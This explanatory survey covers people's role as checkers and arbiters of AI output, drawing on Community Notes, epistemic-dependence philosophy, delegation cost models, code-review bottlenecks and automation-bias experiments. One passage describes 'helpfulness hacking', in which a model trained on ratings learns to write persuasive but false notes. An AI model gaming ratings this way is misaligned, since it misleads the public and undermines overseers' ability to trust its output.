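# People as checkers and judges of AI output: proposals for dividing the work of knowing

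## People as checkers and judges of AI output

AI systems now produce more text, program code, factual claims and mathematical proofs than people can read. Several proposals would change people's role to checking what the systems produce, or settling what will count as true when the answer is in dispute. Philosophers would call this a division of epistemic labour, the work that goes into knowing something. They developed the idea decades ago with human experts and scientists in mind.

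Community Notes, which attaches corrections to misleading posts on the social network X, already works this way. Since September 2025 it has accepted notes from AI programs, but a note becomes public only if human volunteers rate it helpful. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the scheme, describe four weeks of the largest such program's activity in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. The program's widest stream of candidate posts contained about 683,000 posts. A predictive model selected 117,000 of them for a possible note, and language models drafted notes for 77,000. Other models then rejected most of the drafts, so volunteers saw notes on only about 9,000 posts. Of these, 946 ended up with a public note.

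Software and people divide the work in that funnel. Software selects the posts, with help from users who request notes, and writes and screens the drafts. Volunteers check the drafts as raters, people who each give a verdict or score on one item among many. A published formula combines their ratings to decide the outcome. It uses bridging, which means it counts a note as agreed only when people who usually disagree both approve it. The system then records a status for the note, and engineers use those records to train the models that write later notes. People do very little of this work by volume, yet the one program supplied 52% of all the notes that passed. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reports a similar share for eight AI writers in an outside count for May 2026.

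### Relying on people who know better

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, notes that he believes many things, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, without having the evidence for them. Suppose expert A has evidence for a claim p, and layman B has none but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p. Hardwig argues that B's belief in p is then rational, although B's reason is odd because it is not evidence for p. The case for p gets no stronger when B learns that A has looked into it. A chain of people vouching for one another has value only if it ends with someone who has the evidence.

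Epistemic dependence means relying on others for beliefs one cannot check oneself. Hardwig counts such a belief as rational even when the person who holds it cannot carry out the inquiry, assess the evidence behind it, or even understand that evidence. Otherwise, he points out, people would become less rational as their culture's knowledge grew.

A layperson can check an expert only by asking another expert, and so still depends on experts. The layperson can also raise objections, but has to let the expert or the expert's peers decide whether they are sound. The layperson can look without help for signs that the expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. Experts are in much the same position inside their own fields. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, for which some 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years on collecting the data alone. Many of the authors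 would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it. So either a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence, or the community knows it and no single member does. Hardwig leaves that choice to the reader.

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asks how a community of inquirers should divide its work. He imagines chemists who want to find the structure of a very important molecule, either by using X-ray crystallography or by guessing and building toy models. Everyone agrees that crystallography gives an individual the better chance, so every chemist, being rational, uses it, and the problem remains unsolved.

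The mathematics is short. Give each method a ceiling on its chance of success, p₁ for the better one and p₂ for the worse. With n workers the chance is p(1 − e^(−kn)), where k measures how quickly a method repays extra effort. Kitcher assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed, so a community of N workers does best by adding up the two chances and putting

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

people on the better method and the rest on the other, provided that kN exceeds ln p₁ − ln p₂. Take twenty chemists, k = 0.2 and ceilings of 0.6 and 0.3 (invented figures). If all twenty use the better method, their chance of success is 0.59. If eight of them switch, it is 0.785. Kitcher adds that chemists who only want a prize may do better than high-minded ones, since it pays some of them to leave a crowded method.

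Weisberg and Muldoon later criticised Kitcher's model. Weisberg's project page *Division of Cognitive Labor* outlines their alternative, an "epistemic landscape" whose payoffs scientists learn only by exploring it. Kitcher also assumes, in passing, that any answer a method delivers is recognisably correct or incorrect. This assumption matters most here because it means that checking in his model takes no time or effort and never fails.

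### When the producer is a machine

In October 2026, OpenAI released 719 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts, more than human referees could read in any reasonable time (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026, *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*). About 42% of the main results came with a formalisation, a version that a computer can check. These were written in Lean, a programming language and proof checker that mathematicians widely use for this purpose. Checking the rest has a verification cost, which is the time, money and skill needed to find out whether an output is right. This cost depends on who is checking. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) observes that a claim an expert can assess in minutes may take a novice days. People who cannot check everything can use spot checks, in which they check a few outputs chosen at random. How many errors they find depends on the base rate, the share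 of all outputs that are wrong before anyone checks them.

The gains Kitcher describes also depend on workers taking different approaches. *Diversity and the division of cognitive labor*, a review of the models that followed his, traces many of the benefits to differences among the agents. Like the chemists who all chose crystallography, a thousand copies of one AI model add a lot of labour but possibly very little diversity.

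Hardwig's layman, B, also loses one reason to trust the expert, A. A fluent, well-organised answer used to be a weak sign that A had done the work, but it no longer is. B could also be suspicious of A's motives, which is hard to apply to a program. However, testers can put thousands of questions to an AI system and count its mistakes, which few human experts would tolerate. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) borrows a distinction between an informant, whose testimony people engage with, and a mere source of information, such as a thermometer. People have reason both to calibrate AI systems, as they would a thermometer, and to question them, as they would an informant.

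### Validators and arbiters

A validator is a person who checks an output against an existing standard. An arbiter is a person or body that settles a disputed claim or decides which standard applies.

Suppose a paper states that the largest value is 0.37, and a computation gives 0.3704. A validator can confirm the computation, but an arbiter has to decide whether 0.37 was an exact or a rounded value before anyone can tell whether the paper is right. Eigner and colleagues build their scheme around such decisions. Software and AI do most of the checking, including an audit of fidelity, which means whether the statement that was checked matches the claim its author made. The human responsible for the claim chooses between readings. In a trial run on one ambiguous claim, the tools proved one reading and refuted the other, so calling the claim "verified" would have meant nothing without a ruling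 on what the author meant.

One person can be both a checker and a judge, and a group can have a role that none of its members has alone. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) describes the raters as the "ultimate evaluator and arbiter" of what is helpful. They have that role only as a group, because a formula combines their ratings and no single rater decides the outcome.

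### Three senses of ground truth

Ground truth is the answer that people treat as correct when they score outputs. Writers use the phrase for three different things and switch between them without saying so.

"Ground truth" can mean an independent fact, such as the structure of Kitcher's molecule, which doesn't depend on how the chemists vote. It can also mean the result of an agreed procedure. A note on X counts as helpful because the formula returned that status, and there is no further fact about its status to discover. In machine learning, the term usually means a label in a dataset. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, uses it this way when he describes training, in which software compares a network's output with the expected value and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. If a person supplied the expected value, it is a human label, a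 recorded verdict on one item that engineers use as the reference for correcting or training a model.

Problems arise when one of these is used as a substitute for another. Li and colleagues warn of "helpfulness hacking". If ratings track accuracy only imperfectly, a model that learns from them may get very good at writing persuasive but false notes. The public could then read false notes even though the procedure worked as designed.

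It can be hard to tell from a checking procedure whether a claim is true. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?*, a philosophy paper about AI filters for misinformation, describes a circular problem. To know that a flagged claim is misinformation, the designers must know that their flagging process is reliable, but to know that, they must already know which claims are misinformation. They could test the filter on settled facts, but the paper doubts that success there is much evidence of reliability on contested political claims. It also rejects expert consensus as a solution, since experts sometimes agree for practical reasons while still disagreeing about the facts. It favors having many human intermediaries who contest one another's claims. This gives more chances to catch errors but leaves open who decides when the contest is over.

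### Why people, and the case against them

Of the reasons for having people check AI output, independence has the most engineering behind it. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) argues that a model checking its own work cannot detect the errors it makes consistently. An AI judge, a model that grades outputs in place of a person, may share those errors if it had similar training. Eigner and colleagues make the same point about groups of models: two systems that misread a claim in the same way will agree. This is a better argument for an independent checker than for a human one, since a differently built AI might be independent enough and people share blind spots too.

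One argument for having people judge AI output is legitimacy. Li and colleagues hold that people trust Community Notes because of who evaluates the notes, regardless of who drafts them. Others appeal to responsibility. According to *Ethical LLM-Assisted Research* (2026), scientific authorship requires identifiable humans who accept accountability for their claims. Both arguments would still apply if a machine never made mistakes, but neither is a reason to expect the human verdict to be correct.

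The main doubt about relying on people as checkers is that AI may come to check better than they do. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out the track-record argument, which philosophers first made about human authorities. According to this argument, if a source is reliably more accurate than you, you do best to replace your own reasons with its verdict, because mixing the two lowers accuracy. In an invented example, an AI system gets 95 of a hundred yes-or-no questions right and a person gets 80, with unrelated mistakes. They will disagree on about 23 questions, and the AI will be right on about 19 of those, so a person who overrules it every time they disagree will be wrong in more than four cases out of five.

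Lange does not accept the conclusion. He argues that an AI system can miss reasons that the user has, and that its good record encourages users to assume it has already considered everything. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's answer with too little scrutiny automation bias. The system also shows no hesitation or self-doubt that might put a user on guard. A doctor who drops her own reasoning in favour of an unexplained diagnosis has no basis for that diagnosis.

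So Lange proposes that users treat the AI's output as one weighty reason alongside their others. They would defer to it by default, except in four situations: the question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved itself, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user knows something the system plausibly did not take into account. In the invented example, the human checker's value depends on whether she can pick out the four questions on which she is right and the machine is wrong. She can use Lange's conditions to decide where to look, but they do not establish that people can find such questions, and Lange concedes that his account is demanding in practice.

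### Reliable answers and understanding

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that an AI system cannot be Hardwig's expert A, because a language model completes patterns of words and forms no beliefs about the world. They call the resulting condition "Epistemia", in which a plausible answer replaces evaluation and the reader feels that she knows without having judged anything. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, set aside the question of belief. They define an epistemic AI agent as one that pursues goals of knowledge without sustained human input and changes what people come to know. They argue that to deserve trust, such an agent must show competence, give its reasons in a form that others can prove wrong, and be honest about the limits of its knowledge.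 They also expect human review to come under strain, and list its obsolescence as a risk. They suggest that once agents know more than people in some field, evaluators will no longer be able to mark the answers and will have to judge the quality of the reasoning instead.

Hila takes a position between these two. He starts from an old split in the theory of knowledge over whether a belief is justified whenever a reliable process produced it, or only when the believer has access to the reasons for it. Someone may accept that transfinite numbers (infinite numbers of different sizes) exist because mathematicians are reliable about such things. But to justify the claim, Hila says, one has to understand the proof. He calls this second kind of justified belief reflective knowledge. A society needs both kinds, because each proof needs someone who has followed it and no one can follow them all. He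 argues that language models only pass on information whose grounds people established beforehand, so "human reflective validation remains currently necessary" for anything new that they suggest.

The description in Hila's November 2024 manuscript is out of date, because nobody had established the grounds of OpenAI's new theorems beforehand. When a result comes with a proof in Lean, the reasons are written out step by step, but there may be no person who has understood them. This strengthens Hila's other worry. He expects people who get correct results without effort to stop trying to understand them, and a community in which enough people do that will run short of validators.

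Formal proof checking is also an unusual case for Hardwig's account, in which a chain of trust had to end with someone who has the evidence. When Lean accepts a proof that no human has read, the chain ends at a small checking program. People can understand how that program works, and they can read the statement at the top of the proof to see whether it is the one they wanted.

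## What checking costs and how much of it people can do

It takes much less work to read the statement at the top of a Lean proof than to find the proof. Many tasks are like this. Finding the factors of 8,051 by hand means trying one division after another, but confirming the answer, 83 × 97, takes a single multiplication. A completed sudoku takes a minute or two to check, however long it took to solve.

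Some tasks are much easier to check than to do. Wei (2025) calls this the asymmetry of verification in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, and points out that other tasks take as long to check as to do, or longer. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

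Wei also counts a website such as Instagram as easy to check, because engineers spend years writing it and any layperson can quickly see whether it works. That example is less convincing, because a layperson can see that the photos load but not whether the site leaks passwords. Checks are often easy because they cover only part of what matters. Someone checking a long AI-written market analysis can quickly confirm that the references exist, but confirming that they support the claims takes longer. Length is also a poor guide to the work involved. *Managing Verification Debt* notes that a short answer may contain an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long summary of familiar material can be easy to assess.

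People can make a check easier by preparing for it. Marking a competition problem is trivial with an answer key. Reading a stranger's code is tedious, but a good set of tests will show in seconds whether a program gives the right results. Someone has to write the key or the tests first, so this is mainly worth doing when many outputs face the same check, not for a one-off report, which has no answer key.

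Wei therefore predicts that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it will be to train AI to do it, which he calls verifier's law. Developers train models by having them attempt a task many times and rewarding the attempts that score well, which works best when the scoring is fast, automatic and accurate. He expects AI to solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. If he is right, machines will take over both those tasks and the checking of them, and people will be left to check outputs that nobody knows how to score automatically. The average human check could then get slower as AI gets better.

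### When delegation pays

Suppose a person can do a task herself at cost c_p, or give it to an AI system and check the result at cost c_v. The output is right with probability q, her check catches an error with probability r, and an error she misses costs L. Delegation pays if

c_v + (1 − q)·r·c_p + (1 − q)(1 − r)·L < c_p

She has to check the output every time. If she notices that it is wrong, she also has to do the task by hand. If it is wrong and she doesn't notice, she loses L.

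Take some invented figures in minutes: c_p = 120, c_v = 30, q = 0.8, r = 0.7 and L = 300. The left side is 30 + 16.8 + 18 = 64.8, so delegation saves nearly an hour. If the check takes 90 minutes and a missed error loses her 1,000, the left side is 166.8 and she should do the task herself. The slower check alone would raise the left side to 124.8, which is enough to change the answer, but the larger loss alone would raise it only to 106.8. Delegation is worthwhile with the original figures if the AI is right more than 48% of the time, and with both changes if it is right more than 92% of the time.

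The rule compares checked delegation with manual work, but she has a third option, which is to delegate and not look. In the first example that costs (1 − q)L = 60 minutes, slightly less than delegating with a check. Checking is worth the trouble only if

c_v < (1 − q)·r·(L − c_p)

and here the right side is 25.2 minutes, less than the 30 that the check takes. With L = 1,000 it is 123.2, and she should check if she delegates. So a lot depends on who bears the loss. If a missed error costs her 300 minutes and costs her customers another 700, she will skip a check that the customers would want her to make. A more accurate AI also weakens her reason to check. At q = 0.98, with L still at 1,000, a check is worth only about 12 minutes of her time.

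The rule assumes that she redoes every caught error by hand, that she never rejects a good output, that her own work is faultless and that the AI costs nothing to run. Rejecting one good output in ten would add 9.6 minutes to delegating. Assuming her work is faultless favours doing the task by hand. If she gets 5% of her own tasks wrong, the second example is nearly a tie, at 173.8 minutes against 170. She is also unlikely to know her r, because she doesn't see the errors she misses.

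### Small differences in skill

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses two numbers between 0 and 1: d, the probability that she delegates a task to the AI, and s, the effort she puts into checking its output. More effort catches more errors, with diminishing returns. She receives a benefit if the task succeeds and a loss if it fails, and her own work is sometimes wrong. The break-even rule is a special case in which she delegates everything, never makes a mistake of her own and pays nothing to run the AI. L in that rule is the sum of the benefit and the loss.

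For any fixed level of checking, her payoff is a straight line in d, so it is highest at one of the ends, where she delegates either everything or nothing. If a tiny change in ability turns the slope from negative to positive, her best choice therefore switches from delegating nothing to delegating everything.

By default, the paper assumes that the AI is right 65% of the time and the worker 75%. Consider a worker who loses 1 unit by doing the task herself, gains 8 if it succeeds and loses 6 if it fails. In the model, if her checking skill is 0.35 on the paper's scale, she does everything by hand. At 0.36, she delegates everything and checks at about three-quarters of full effort, which catches about 35% of the AI's errors. Her success rate barely changes, from 75% to about 74%, but her work changes from doing the tasks to checking the AI's output.

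A slower worker, for whom the task costs 2 units, gains from delegating even if she never checks. If her skill is below about 0.17, she doesn't check at all, even though she is unbiased and judges the AI's accuracy correctly. Her success rate then drops to 65%. She is 0.6 units better off, but her employer, who in the default setting gains 14 from a success and loses 12 from a failure, is 2 units worse off.

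Huang and colleagues find that a better AI can make some workers less valuable to the institution, because it encourages them to delegate more and check less. The sudden jumps in how much workers delegate depend on the model's assumption that delegation doesn't get harder as a worker does more of it. If it got steadily harder, she would delegate only part of her work. The model also can't be used to estimate how many real workers are close to a jump.

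### Time with and without AI

METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, has compared the two sides of the break-even rule for programmers, leaving out L. In its experiments, developers list the tasks they plan to do, and METR randomly decides for each one whether they may use AI. The recorded time covers the whole task, including checking and repairing the AI's work.

The first experiment dates from early 2025. According to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 developers did 246 tasks on mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Most of the developers used models from the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 generation.

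A second experiment began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on the tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

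METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the experiment was losing the cases in which AI helped most. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Other developers refused to take part, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed.

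People's own estimates are much higher. In a METR (2026) survey, 349 technical workers gave median estimates of a 3x gain in speed and a 1.4x to 2x gain in the value of their work. Developers in the early 2025 experiment overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points, so there is reason to discount these answers. METR's staff, who know about that result, gave the lowest estimates of added value of any group. In a separate study of transcripts from seven of its staff, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time spent on assisted tasks by a factor of 1.5 to 13, and called this a soft upper bound on the real gain.

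AI very probably saves programmers time now, but nobody has a good measurement of how much. All these figures also cover only the person who does the task and leave out the time a colleague has to spend reviewing the code.

### The queue for review

Checking 10,000 outputs at 20 minutes each would take one person about 417 eight-hour days, or more than a year and a half of full-time work. Software companies have run into this limit early because most of them already had people checking code. A programmer submits a set of changes, called a pull request, and a colleague reads it before it goes into the product.

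Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company in July and August 2026 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. The median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review. At eight hours a week, one person would need eight years to check those 10,000 outputs. Since the arrival of AI-written code, 56% had found it harder to keep up with the volume, while 22% had found it easier. Oversized pull requests had become more common for 60% and less common for 13%. Nearly half said they more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to.

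Some of the extra work comes from authors who haven't read their own code. In the survey, 49% said authors were now more often unable to explain a change, and 26% said less often. Reviewers used to check code less closely when it came from colleagues with a good record. One of the 24 developers interviewed said that now "every PR needs to have the exact same scrutiny", as if an intern had written it. Reviewers have therefore lost a quick way to estimate q in the break-even rule.

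On the positive side, more developers said that missing context in pull request descriptions had become rarer than said it had become more common. These answers are also perceptions, from the 9% of invited developers who responded.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, instead use activity records to follow 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told engineers to double the number of pull requests they completed, and they reached that target in the tenth month. Over the same period the load on each reviewer doubled, and within months of the order automated review covered more of the code than human review did.

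Other surveys point in the same direction. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and managers, 45% of whom named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. 47% said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code that those agents had written. CodeRabbit sponsored the survey and sells AI code review, so it had an interest in at least the first result.

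Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found large gains in coding but much smaller ones in released software. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at a low 0.25. In economists' standard formula, with equal weights on the two and human effort held fixed, even unlimited AI effort would raise output by only 26%. The equal weights are illustrative, and "human effort" covers more than review, but the calculation shows how a slow human step can keep a very large gain elsewhere from raising output much.

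### A model of the gap

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the comparison to a whole economy. They give each task a cost to automate and a cost to verify:

c_A = H / (K × (A + P))

c_H = w × t / S

H is the amount of information in the task, K is computing power, and A and P are public and proprietary knowledge. Automation gets cheaper as K, A and P grow. In the second formula, w is an expert's wage, S is her experience, and t is the time until the outcome is known, which might be milliseconds for a programming error and years for a venture-capital investment.

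Firms automate a task when c_A is below the human wage, and can afford to check the result when c_H is below some budget B. The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that firms would automate minus the share that people can afford to check. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that it is only a rough gauge of the danger. Suppose that, out of ten tasks, firms would automate six and people can afford to check five. The gap is one task in ten, but if only three tasks are in both groups, firms would automate three that nobody can afford to check.

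In the model, enough computing power lets machines do every task cheaply. The share of work that is both automated and checked cannot exceed the share people can afford to check, so human checking becomes the limit. Firms may still automate tasks that no one checks, because others bear part of the loss. These results follow almost directly from the model's definitions. The paper's pessimism comes from its reasons for thinking that human checking will stay scarce.

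One of those reasons depends partly on how the model classifies checks. Once a check becomes measurable, as when programmers replace reading with an automatic test, it counts as execution in the model. By definition, verification then includes only the checking that nobody has managed to automate, so it is bound to be scarce. But a firm that replaces a day of expert reading with a test has still saved a day of checking.

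The model also assumes a heavy penalty when AI checks AI. Measured costs fall, but the system drifts faster from what people wanted because the checker and the producer have the same blind spots. Catalini and colleagues assume the multiplier for this drift is much greater than 1 but don't estimate it. People can measure how much two systems' errors overlap, though, and the overlap will differ between pairs. If the multiplier were near 1, handing checks to AI would look like a good way to close the gap.

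The waiting time t also matters a great deal. In the model, checking an investment is very expensive, even if reading the file takes only an afternoon, because the expert has to answer for the result until it is known. That expense is closer to the price of insurance than to the cost of checking. Finally, the stock of experience shrinks as machines take over the work juniors used to learn from, unless firms pay for practice in some other way.

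### Can people check faster?

MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), a press release about the model, describes the time a person needs to check AI work as "fixed by biology". But in the paper's formulas, better records and monitoring can shorten this time, t, and training can raise S. Stricter liability would raise B, because firms that have to pay for errors will spend more on finding them.

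Even if reading speed is fixed, the amount someone has to read can change. Osmani writes in *Agentic Code Review* (2026) that people read no faster than they ever did, but that AI agents now sort his incoming pull requests, which has changed how he spends his time. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 79% of those asked how they used AI in review said they used it to understand a pull request and guide their reading. Of those asked about its effects, 68% said it had made their reviewing faster and 11% said slower.

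Yet the developers who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't. Newman and colleagues suspect that people turn to AI review because they are swamped, which would explain the link without AI making anything worse. METR's results also give some reason to doubt self-reported speed. Most likely, individual reviews did get faster, but the number and size of pull requests grew by more.

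So human checking can be sped up, but in code review the savings so far have not kept pace with the output. Developers in the survey thought the benefit was greatest when their organisations made room for review and when authors did more of the work before submitting. Newman and colleagues recommend requiring authors to go through rounds of AI review first, which raises q before a colleague spends any time on the code.

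### Checking a sample

Catalini and colleagues regard sampling as inevitable because the supply of experts grows more slowly than machine output. If 2% of the 10,000 outputs from the earlier example are bad, the chance that 100 random checks find at least one bad output is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 0.87. At 20 minutes each, those checks take about 33 hours, compared with 3,333 hours to check every output.

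But the batch contains 200 bad items, and the sample will turn up about two of them, leaving about 198 in place. Spot checks let people learn with little effort whether a batch has a problem, but they remove very few of the errors. Their value depends on what people do next, such as rejecting the whole batch or finding the fault that produced the errors.

The figure of 0.87 also assumes that the checker recognises every bad item she looks at. If she catches only 70% of them, the figure falls to 0.76. If one item in a thousand is bad, a sample of 100 has less than a 10% chance of including any bad items. Even if all 100 items checked are good, the share of bad items could still be nearly 3% at the usual 95% confidence level, or almost 300 items in this batch.

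*Managing Verification Debt* uses the term "verification debt" for the checking that someone still has to do before people can rely on a claim, method or result. An unchecked output may be correct, and it creates debt only when someone stops treating it as provisional and builds on it, for instance by designing an experiment around an AI system's untested suggestion. Each further step makes an error more damaging and the original reasoning harder to reconstruct.

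Catalini and colleagues would limit the debt by tying the volume of AI work to the share that people can verify. In their formula, a firm that raises the verified share from 50% to 75% can double its volume without letting more bad work through, if the AI is no less reliable. *Managing Verification Debt* proposes selective checking, because checking every proposition would halt research. Researchers would keep a map of which claims depend on which, and stop at "decision gates" before any step with serious consequences. There they would check only the claims that step relies on, and a named person would have to accept responsibility for whatever remained unchecked.

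## How well people catch errors in AI work

Delegating work to AI is worthwhile only if the person who checks it catches enough of the errors. The delegation example used an invented catch rate of 70%. In experiments, the rate has ranged from about 20% to 80%, depending on who is checking, how hard the material is and what else is on the screen.

A check can fail in several ways. Suppose an AI-written summary gives a drug trial's enrollment as 412 patients, but the original paper gives it as 214. The checker may never open the paper, or she may open it and miss the discrepancy. If the error is in the statistics, she may read the right page but not know enough to see the problem. She may suspect an error but be reassured by the AI's fluent explanation. She may also reject a correct figure. A link to the right page might help a checker who wouldn't otherwise have looked, but it won't help one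 who can't follow the statistics.

Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer, describes a "verification burden" of thought, time and motivation in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026). Someone writing a report generally knows when it is finished, but someone checking it has no obvious point at which to stop, because they don't know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what it would look like. A checker who finds a mistake has to correct it and check again, and one who finds nothing has little to show for the effort.

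### Automation bias

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described much of this in 1983 in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers automate a job because people do it unreliably, and then ask a person to watch the machine. Bainbridge cited research in which even motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when little was happening. She also expected operators who no longer did the job by hand to lose the skill needed to spot a fault or take over.

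*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes some recent evidence of that loss of skill from a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. When working without AI, they found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before their clinics introduced it and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study had no control group, so a change in the mix of patients could also explain the drop.

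In their 2010 review of automation research, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey traced both poor monitoring and automation bias largely to where people direct their attention. They found the problem in experts as well as novices, and concluded that training and instructions do not reliably prevent it. Psychologists distinguish two kinds of error, and *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* applies this distinction to clinical work. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice despite having information against it, and errors of omission when they fail to act because the system didn't prompt them.

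Researchers have produced both kinds of error in breast screening. Sánchez recounts an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Sánchez also describes an eye-tracking study of omission errors among ten readers from Britain's National Health Service. Their median detection rate for cancers that the AI had failed to mark was 71% without AI and 39% with it.

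Neither experiment shows how large the effect would be in a working clinic, because both included far more AI errors than a radiologist would normally see and no patient's care depended on the answers. The weakness may not be specific to AI advice. Sánchez cites another experiment in which wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

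### When errors are rare

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong. A checker catches 70% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the good outputs. She finds 14 errors and misses 6, but she also raises 49 false alarms, because 5% of 980 is 49. Only 14 of her 63 flags, or 22%, are right. The result depends heavily on the base rate, even though her ability is the same throughout:

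| Errors in 1,000 outputs | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 140 | 60 | 40 | 78% |
| 20 | 14 | 6 | 49 | 22% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 50 | 3% |

Sánchez reports an outside test of the Epic Sepsis Model, software that hundreds of American hospitals had installed to warn clinicians of sepsis. It missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians had not noticed how badly it performed because they checked its alerts one patient at a time.

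A checker whose flags are nearly always wrong will start to flag less. This can be quite reasonable. If p is the share of outputs that are wrong, she should flag an output only when

(how much likelier the evidence is if the output is wrong than if it is right) > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If 20 outputs in 1,000 are wrong, the odds that a given output is correct are 49 to 1. If two are wrong, the odds are 499 to 1, so a checker needs about ten times stronger evidence before she objects. The standard model of signal detection treats the evidence for right and wrong outputs as two overlapping bell curves. In that model, a checker who cuts her false alarms from 5% of correct outputs to 0.5% will catch 34% of the errors instead of 70%. She would look careless to anyone who counted her misses, though her ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones hasn't changed.

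Vigilance falls as errors become rarer. Feigh gives the example of airport screening, where inspectors miss unusual threats more often than common ones because they easily conclude that a rare threat isn't there. She adds that checking a usually reliable system feels unproductive, which reduces the motivation to check. Rare errors also give checkers little practice in recognising them.

Still, a better AI system can leave fewer errors even if people check it less carefully. With two errors in 1,000 and a catch rate of 34%, about 1.3 errors get through, compared with 6 in the original example. The danger is greater when people check less carefully because a system seems reliable, and it is then used on a kind of problem where it isn't.

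### Experiments with planted errors

Researchers usually measure how many errors people catch by planting them, so that they know where the errors are. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, did this in three experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly instructed to give either the correct answer or the tempting one, with a short explanation.

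In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without the chatbot got 45.8% of the answers right. Those who had it got 71.0% right on questions where its answer was correct and 31.5% where its answer was wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions, and when it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it about 80% of the time. Their confidence was also nearly 12 points higher on a 100-point scale, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

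The 80% figure probably overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the tempting answer without any help. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% allows for this. But it also includes questions on which nobody consulted the chatbot, so the effect on people who did ask must have been larger.

Shaw and Nave call this uncritical adoption "cognitive surrender". Across the three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot and received a wrong answer adopted it 73% of the time, overruled it and answered correctly 20% of the time, and rejected it but gave a different wrong answer the other 7% of the time. In those last cases, more suspicion alone would not have helped. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that advice that was almost always wrong made people less willing to admit they didn't know, even when accuracy was rewarded.

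Doctors can also be misled by errors in AI advice, even when they have training in AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 participants, who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o. For one group, the researchers had put serious errors into its advice on three of the cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants consulted it, and the group with the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained group for comparison. The course may have reduced the effect of the errors, but it did not eliminate it.

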